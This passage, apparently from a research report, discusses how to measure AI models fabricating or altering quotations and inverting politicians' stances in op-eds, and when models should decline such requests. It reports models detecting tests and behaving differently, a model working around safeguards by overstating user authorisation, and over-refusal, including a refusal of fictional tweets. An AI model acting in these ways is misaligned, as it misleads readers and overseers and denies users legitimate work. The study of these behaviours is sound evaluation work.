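A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support it without that passage. A citation scores 1 for precision if it isn't irrelevant and the statement's recall is 1. Recall matched human judgements 85.1% of the time, and precision matched them 77.6% of the time.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's precision score overlooks citations that support only part of a statement. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example where a sentence makes two claims and one source covers both. ALCE then treats a second source as redundant, even though it is a reasonable reference for one of the claims.

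ALCE suits answers in which almost every sentence has a citation, but few op-eds have any. An accurate quotation from Ruiz with no citation would score 0 for recall, while a false one could score 1 if the draft cited a page that repeats it. ALCE's citation scores also don't measure whether the quoted words are exact.

Measures from 2026 score these failures separately. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores whether a cited link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the stated facts. The strongest models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance but only 39% to 77% on the facts, so checking only the links would make citations look more reliable than they are. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores legal citations for existence, fidelity and applicability, and these criteria also work well for quotations. If a draft quoted Ruiz's first sentence to show that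 she likes the bill, the quotation would pass on existence and fidelity but fail on applicability.

When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for a better one. This raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from poorly chosen quotations. In an op-ed, the same step would help distinguish a badly chosen quotation from a view the person doesn't hold.

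### Auditing models against written rules

Another approach is to test models against the rules AI companies publish. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 read each rule, thought of situations that might test it and wrote prompts for them, using earlier results to choose the next situations. *SpecEval* kept 20 prompts per rule, selected to draw both good and bad answers, for a total of 2,360 prompts covering 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google's Sparrow project. Sixteen models from six companies answered the prompts, and three models judged whether the answers complied with the rules.

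The main result is for "three-way consistency", in which a company's model answers prompts about that company's rules and then judges its own answers. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. This is a modest standard, since a company has little reason to object to its own model as the judge. The scores are also a poor way to rank the companies, because each faced different rules.

Judges can also apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges failed three models for explaining CPR to someone whose friend was unconscious beside a pool. A judge that applied Anthropic's sentence about fictional quotes just as literally would fail the sketch in which Ruiz declares war on bicycles.

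People also found the judging hard. Three raters labelled 60 answers, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to most answers complying. That does lower kappa, but the raters may just have disagreed about what the rules meant.

SpecEval didn't cover Anthropic's quotation rule because it used the company's 2023 constitution, which predates the rule. A researcher could test the rule the same way, but the judge would receive only the rule, the prompt and the answer, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real. An audit of this rule would also need source documents.

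OpenAI has since published its own version, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt has a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. The researchers checked these notes against answers that people had labelled, which should prevent some mistakes like the one about CPR. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, mostly simple everyday requests, so it couldn't measure an error that occurs in one quotation out of twenty.

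### A test designed for op-eds

A direct test would pair each persuasive request with a neutral one about the same person and issue. One prompt might ask for an op-ed on the mileage charge that discusses Senator Ruiz, and the other for a summary of the debate that includes her position. Comparing the drafts would show how much the request to persuade adds to the error rate, which the persuasion studies couldn't measure.

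A proper test would use real politicians, including little-known ones and those who disagree with their party. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, takes parties' positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, but a researcher would need voting records and transcripts to establish individual politicians' positions.

The requests should also vary in whether they ask for a quotation, whether search is on and whether the thesis agrees with the person's record. For example, an op-ed against the charge agrees with Ruiz's record, while one in favour conflicts with it. These three choices give eight persuasive requests for each combination of person and issue. Neutral requests have no thesis, so there are only four of them. With 100 combinations, that makes 1,200 drafts per model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) uses a similar crossed design on a much larger scale, pairing true and false claims with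 real citations, invented citations or none.

Testing the conditions in combination helps identify why a model invents quotations. If it invents quotations for Ruiz mostly when her real views don't support the op-ed, it is probably making them up to serve the argument. If it invents them equally often when her views do support the op-ed, it is more likely just adding a quotation where one usually appears.

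How much the person has said about the issue also matters. Naboulsi compares questions that have well-known references, real but obscure references, or no correct reference. For quotations, the equivalents are a famous line, a remark in a single transcript, and an issue the politician has never spoken about, where any quotation must be false. If a model invents quotations only because it can't recall the real words, it should invent them about equally often in the last two cases.

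*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) always gives models an "unsure" option, so that the format never forces them to invent an answer. Most people who ask for an op-ed don't offer such an option, so the main test shouldn't either, but it should count a placeholder as a success. A second version could add a sentence telling the model that a gap is fine, to measure how much that helps. Researchers could also test whether models repeat false quotations that a user supplies. A good source of these is *QuoteKG* (2022), a database of quotations that marks some as misattributed.

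### The four rates

Raters would list every quotation and stance that a draft credits to a real person and compare each with the record. They would count an inaccurate quotation as altered if they could identify the remark it came from, and as fabricated if they couldn't find a source. The counts in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | Formula | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | quotations with no source ÷ all quotations | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
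| Alteration rate | quotations with unmarked changes ÷ all quotations | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |
| Inversion rate | stances opposite to the record ÷ all stances on issues where the record shows a position | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless requests declined ÷ all harmless requests | 6 of 200 | 3% |

At a fabrication rate of 5%, the chance that a draft with four quotations contains at least one fabrication is

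1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

if errors are independent. The 1,000 quotations would fill 250 such drafts, and about 46 of them would be affected. But if fabrications always came in pairs, the same 50 would affect only 25 drafts, or 10%. Researchers should therefore count the affected drafts directly.

The inversion rate rests on only 12 cases, so it is uncertain. An approximate 95% interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.022

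or roughly 2% to 6%. Halving its width would take four times as many stances. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because a model that misunderstands Ruiz will tend to get her wrong in several drafts. A better method is to recalculate the rate many times on random resamples of the politicians, keeping all the stances credited to each one together.

Comparing two kinds of draft takes more data than measuring one. If 5% of 1,000 quotations in persuasive drafts were fabricated, and 3% of 1,000 in neutral drafts, the difference would be 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.7. A test of this size could only just detect that difference.

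The over-refusal rate matters because a model can avoid every fabrication by declining every request. A draft with a placeholder shouldn't count as a refusal. This rate doesn't detect a model that writes drafts but never quotes anyone, so researchers should also report how often drafts include a genuine quotation when the user asked for one and one exists.

A simple count of alterations doesn't show how serious each one is. Changing Ruiz's "should" to "must" and changing her "against" to "for" each add one to the count, but only the second reverses her vote. Peters and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their scores, which give the same weight to a minor unsupported detail and an invented central argument. Their procedure suggests a partial solution, since the judges answer only descriptive yes-or-no questions and the researchers apply the scoring rules afterwards. If raters recorded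 whether each change affected the meaning, people who disagree about how serious a change is could still use the same labels.

### Proving that someone never said something

No search can prove that someone never said a sentence, and quotations have no indexes comparable to those for published works. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reference as fabricated if it is missing from four indexes and a manual review doesn't find it either. The paper says that a real but unindexed work could still be misclassified. It recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine that a narrower search might have missed.

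Even a small miss rate matters when fabrications are rare. Suppose the search fails to find the source of 2% of genuine quotations. If F is the true number of fabrications among the 1,000, then

F + 0.02 × (1,000 − F) = 50

which gives F ≈ 31. About 19 of the 50 apparent fabrications would be real quotations, and the true rate would be about 3%. It is therefore more accurate to report "no source found" than "fabricated", and to estimate the miss rate by running the same search on quotations known to be genuine. For a small sample, researchers could also ask the politicians' offices.

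The opposite error is to accept an invented quotation because many sites have copied it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), researchers inserted false claims into real news articles and asked models whether to believe them. One model accepted 57% of the false claims when it saw every copied report, but only 9% when it saw one report from each chain of copies. Ten websites that attribute the same line to Ruiz may all have copied it from one source, and only that source should count. Counting only original sources doesn't help if several outlets collude to publish the same falsehood.

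Evaluators can avoid this problem by inventing a politician and giving the model a complete set of documents about them. Any quotation missing from the documents is then certainly fabricated. But this tests only how faithfully the model uses documents, not what it would invent from memory about a real senator.

Politicians also change their positions, and reporting an outdated view is a different mistake from reversing one the person has always held. Rashkin and colleagues' definition already ties each statement to a time, and raters should do the same with stances. They should compare each draft with the person's position on the day the model wrote the draft, and count outdated stances separately.

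### Errors by the judging model

Because human rating is slow, most large tests use a model as the judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed only 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim, and the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. In LegalCiteTrust, the judge agreed much more closely with the expert (kappa of 0.82), so evaluators have to measure a judge's accuracy separately for each task.

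Even an accurate judge can distort a low rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians first developed for imperfect tests. For inversions, sensitivity is the share of real inversions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correctly reported stances that it leaves alone. Then

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

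Suppose the judge flags 12 stances, or 4% of the total, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%, which corresponds to about 7 stances instead of 12. If the specificity were 0.95, the formula would give −1.2%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) got negative rates in three of four cases when it estimated specificity from three labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction is unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator is close to zero.

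Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point would take about 750 stances that people had labelled as correctly reported. This example's test has only 300 stances, so having people check them all would be less work. A model judge makes more sense in larger tests. It should preferably come from a different company than the model being tested, since Ahmed and colleagues found that two of their judges slightly favoured their own answers. The people who check the judge's work shouldn't see its verdicts first, because that tends to make them agree with it.

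### Models that recognise a test

A model might also quote more carefully when it detects signs of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

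There are signs that recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't have to. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that looked like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous.

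Pairing the requests helps somewhat, because suspicion that lowers both error rates equally won't create a false difference between them. But an op-ed that needs support from a known opponent looks more like a trap than a plain summary does. A model might therefore be most careful where it would otherwise invent the most, which would hide the effect of persuasion.

Prompts adapted from real users' requests would be harder for the model to recognise as a test. Researchers could also measure how test-like each prompt seems to the model and check whether the fabrication rate rises as prompts become more realistic. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that, if it does, the safety claim should be restricted to the conditions that the evidence covers. A company could go further and check a sample of the persuasive drafts its models write for users, with those users' permission.

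## When a model should decline

Measuring over-refusal requires first deciding which requests a model should fulfil. The three views of invented quotations lead to different answers, but the difference is usually over a sentence or two in a draft that a model could write under any of them.

### Nine requests

The table gives each view's answer in its plainest form, before its defenders make any exceptions.

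| Request | Never invent quotations | Leave it to the writer | Use only traced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| An op-ed with an invented quotation from Ruiz | Write it without the quotation | Write it | Write it without the quotation |
| An op-ed with a quotation the user supplies without a source | Write it | Write it | Look for the source first |
| A speech for Ruiz to deliver | Write it | Write it | Write it |
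| A press-release quotation for Ruiz to approve | Leave a gap | Write it | Leave a gap |
| A labelled parody of Ruiz | Decline | Write it | Decline |
| A practice debate with the model as Ruiz | Probably decline | Write it | Use only answers she has given |
| A celebrity's testimonial in an advertisement | Leave a gap | Write it | Use only the celebrity's real words |
| A statement that Ruiz supports a bill | Write it | Write it | Check her record first |
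| The same parody with its label removed | Decline | Write it | Decline |

All three agree only about the speech, which becomes Ruiz's own when she gives it. A line in it that quotes the transport minister still needs a source.

A source requirement covers some requests that a fixed rule about invented quotations doesn't, because the model invents no quotation itself. For example, the user might supply a quotation or ask for a plain statement that Ruiz supports a bill.

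Even on the drafting-tool view, which looks the most permissive, a model should decline to write a celebrity's testimonial if the user mentions that the celebrity has never heard of the product and will never see the advertisement. Defenders of this view rely on the law, and one of the situations where the FTC has held toolmakers responsible is when they have reason to know that a customer plans to break the rules on testimonials. The user's remark gives the model's maker reason to know this.

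### What decides the cases

A model should write that Ruiz supports a bill only if a source shows that she does. If her record shows that she voted against it, the model should say so and write that she opposed it in that vote instead. It should do the same if it is given a quotation that contradicts her record. Such a quotation is a good example of a false or unsupported premise. OpenAI revised its guidance on these premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

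A model should decline to write the speech, the press release or the testimonial if the person hasn't agreed to it. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* makes a similar distinction. It prohibits fake endorsements and testimonials but allows drafts of remarks that a person will deliver. The policy covers campaigns, so it wouldn't apply to a bicycle advertisement, but the distinction is useful there too.

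A testimonial can be false even if the person quoted agrees to it. Suppose a bicycle company asks for a line in which Ruiz says, "I ride mine to the chamber every day." Her approval would make the wording hers, but the claim would still be false if she drives to work. The model should ask what she has actually said about the bicycle, or leave that part for her to fill in.

A model also can't confirm that anyone has agreed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a man describes himself and asks the model to change his vote. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target. The same reasoning, applied strictly, would stop a model from drafting a quotation for anyone who claims to work for Ruiz. But the press officer would then get no quotation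 at all, whereas general arguments still give the man most of what he wanted.

A better answer is to write a press release with a gap for the quotation and a separate note that offers Ruiz two or three wordings to choose from or change. An honest user in a hurry then can't send out unapproved words by forgetting to delete a label, although a dishonest one can still copy a line from the note into the release.

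A model should decline to write parody if readers would take the words as real without the label. The sketch about bicycles easily passes this test, but a deadpan endorsement of the mileage charge fails it, even when labelled as parody.

When a user asks for the label to be removed, the right response depends mostly on whether people would believe the piece. If nobody would, removing the label does little harm, and a satire site that already labels every page has a good reason to ask. If the piece is believable, the model should keep the label and offer to make the joke broader. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 making a similar judgement when a user wanted a scene for a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model engaged with the scene but withheld the script of the call, because the script would have worked just as well outside the novel.

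In a practice debate, the model can head its answers "Practice opponent" instead of "Senator Ruiz", so that a copied page doesn't contain a false quotation. The British experiment with imitated panellists suggests that a leaked transcript could easily pass for a real one. The model should also base its answers on Ruiz's speech and vote, so that the candidate prepares for arguments Ruiz might make.

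A model can write words for a real person if a source contains them, if the person will approve them before anyone publishes them, or if no reader would believe the person said them, even without the label. The model can apply this test without guessing anyone's motives. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models never to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. Asking "Where did she say this?" is different, because the op-ed should include the source.

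The test is harder to apply over a long conversation. Anthropic reports that when it tested Opus 5, the failures it found in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Its reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A user who first asks for a labelled parody and later for a version without the label is relying on both weaknesses, perhaps unintentionally. On weapons, Anthropic asks Claude to judge a conversation's cumulative output and not each message alone. The same approach would help with invented quotations and misstated views, though the stakes are far lower.

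### Responses short of refusal

When a request fails the test, the model can usually still write the op-ed. Suppose the user wants a piece in favour of the mileage charge and asks for a paragraph with an invented endorsement from Ruiz. The model can write that paragraph honestly in at least four ways.

If the model can search, it can find her speech and quote it:

> Even Senator Ana Ruiz, who voted against the bill, told the chamber that "people who drive more should pay more for the roads." Her objection was that "this bill punishes the farmer who lives far from town." A rebate for rural drivers would answer it.

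This is probably the best version. It turns Ruiz from a supporter into a critic the writer can answer, and anyone can check the quotations.

A paraphrase with a source suits a piece that has little room, or a speaker whose wording is long and tangled:

> In her speech on the bill, Senator Ruiz accepted that people who use the roads more should pay more, but she opposed this charge as unfair to farmers who live far from town.

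The draft would link to the transcript. A model can misstate her position more easily in a paraphrase than in a quotation, so the source matters just as much.

A model that can't search can leave a placeholder:

> [Quotation from Senator Ruiz on road charging, if her office supplies one. Check how she voted before describing her position.]

The wording around a placeholder needs care because it can also misstate a person's views. "As Senator Ruiz, a champion of the charge, puts it, [quotation]" contains no false quotation, but it still reverses her position. If the surrounding text is accurate, a user who forgets to fill the placeholder may print something embarrassing, as the Wyoming newspaper did with its leftover AI text, but won't mislead anyone about Ruiz.

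Finally, the model can argue without her:

> Fuel tax made sense when every car burned fuel. A commuter who drives 20,000 miles a year in an electric car pays none of it, yet wears out the same roads as everyone else.

A model can always write this version, because it needs no search and no record of Ruiz's views. The user loses the most when Ruiz's support was the whole point of the piece, but that piece could not have been written honestly, since she doesn't support the charge.

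Whichever version the model chooses, it should tell the user what it changed. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar point with an example in which a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. It counts both a flat refusal and an unexplained answer in kilometres as failures. The model should say that it can't use miles and then answer in kilometres. For the op-ed, one sentence would be enough: "I found no record of Senator Ruiz supporting the charge, so I quoted her speech against the bill instead."

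There is some evidence that models trained to respond this way do better than models trained mainly to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which teaches the model to keep its answer safe while still helping where it can. In controlled experiments and a comparison between a GPT-5 model and o3, an older model trained to refuse, the company found that models trained with safe-completions were safer, especially on requests that could serve good or bad ends. Their failures were also less severe, and they were much more helpful. None of this work concerned quotations specifically, but a request for a quotation from Ruiz could clearly serve either end.

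### What over-refusal costs now

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests outright. Anthropic tests its models on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API with no system prompt. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes the rule on quotations, it refused 0.34%. Opus 5 refused 0.47% there, and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54%.

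The same tests show what those extra refusals bought. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely, compared with 94.67% through the API. The gain of almost 5 percentage points looks like a bargain beside a loss of a third of a point, but harmless requests are far more common. Suppose that 1 in 100 sensitive requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the changes would then be

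1,000 × 0.0486 ≈ 49 fewer harmful answers

99,000 × 0.0034 ≈ 337 more needless refusals

or about seven refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That may well be worth it when the harmful answers concern drugs or self-harm. For a false line in a bake-sale flyer it plainly wouldn't be. Again, these figures are for the whole system prompt, not the sentence about quotations.

Results are slightly worse for political requests. Anthropic tests models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides on 150 topics, and many of the prompts ask for persuasion. Through the API, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of these prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. It refused none of a separate set of 300 harmless prompts about elections, though with a sample that size the true rate could be as high as about 1%. According to Anthropic, two older models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, responded appropriately to 100% and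 99.8%, respectively, of a mix of legitimate and harmful election requests.

OpenAI also counts needless refusals as one of the five kinds of political bias it tests for, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. This makes sense, since a model that writes op-eds for one side but declines to write them for the other influences the debate without expressing an opinion.

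All these figures come from companies testing their own models, and each company also chooses which prompts count as harmless. Anthropic describes a case in which Opus 5 declined to write tweets in which a set of fictional people react to a debate, on the grounds that the tweets could serve as a template for faking public opinion. Anthropic presented the refusal as an improvement, but a novelist or teacher who had asked for the tweets would have called it over-refusal, and could fairly have pointed out that the people were fictional.

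The figures also leave out the problem that matters most for quotations, which is an answer the user can't use. Anthropic counts a refusal when the model declines to engage with a prompt. An op-ed with a placeholder would presumably count as an answer, and so would a press release that lacked only the quotation the press officer had asked for. A model could therefore have an over-refusal rate of zero and still be useless to Ruiz's staff. A better test would have people with real drafting jobs judge whether they could use what the model gave them.

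### Objections to each view's answers

A rule that bans only invented quotations would do little to prevent false claims about a person's views. A user who can't get an invented quotation attributed to Senator Ruiz can ask for "Senator Ruiz backs the charge" instead, which makes the same false claim without quotation marks.

Defenders of the rule can reply by extending it to views that a person's record doesn't support. The extended rule is harder to apply, because positions need interpretation in a way that quotations don't. Ruiz accepted the principle behind the charge but rejected the bill, and people could argue in good faith about whether she is "open to" a different version. The extended rule should cover only statements of fact about her position, not arguments about what her principles imply.

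The best objection to requiring a published source for every quotation is that no quotation has one the first time it is printed. A campaigner who interviewed someone this morning has that person's words in a notebook, where no search will find them. A model that refused to use them could only help people repeat quotations that had already been published.

The model can treat the user as the source, using the words exactly as supplied and attributing them to the interview, with its date. It shouldn't vouch for them or improve them. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models transform some restricted material that a user pastes in, since the user already has it, as long as the model adds nothing disallowed. Quotations need a stricter rule, because even correcting the grammar would change what Ruiz said. If the campaigner made up the interview, the campaigner is responsible, so the drafting-tool view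 is right about this case.

The most serious objection to that view arises when nobody reads the draft. Suppose a campaign group sets up an AI agent to write an op-ed every week and post it to the group's website, and one week the agent adds an endorsement from Ruiz that nobody asked for. The group is still answerable for what it publishes. But the view depends on a writer reviewing the model's text before it is published, and in this case no person chose the words or had a chance to question them.

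Its defenders can reply that the group chose to publish without reading, just as a newspaper might choose to have no editors. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help Ruiz, who would still have to prove actual malice. Anyone who wants to leave responsibility with the writer should therefore want agents to stop and find a person to take that role. OpenAI gives an example in its Model Spec of an agent that has to analyse customer feedback and post a summary to a public blog. The agent should propose showing the user the draft before publishing it. OpenAI's concern there is customers' privacy, but the same pause would let someone notice an invented quotation from a senator.

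OpenAI goes further for campaigns and prohibits public-facing agents. It also prohibits messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. The company evidently doesn't consider human review enough when campaign messages are produced at scale.

Several answers in the table change when agents may publish. A placeholder doesn't work on a live web page, so the agent should hold the piece or leave Ruiz out of the argument. It should also leave out any quotation the user supplied without a source until someone confirms it, since no editor will see a warning. The agent can still publish parody if it is obviously a joke, preferably with a label that the website adds to every post. The answer for the speech stays the same, because Ruiz will read it whoever wrote it.

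Unlike most chatbots, an agent can also email Ruiz's office and ask for a quotation. It then needs a reliable way to recognise approval. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The company also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored internally. Those cases didn't involve quotations, but an agent that posts thousands of articles has many chances to mistake silence for consent. The publishing software should therefore require a recorded reply from Ruiz's office before it releases a new quotation in her name.
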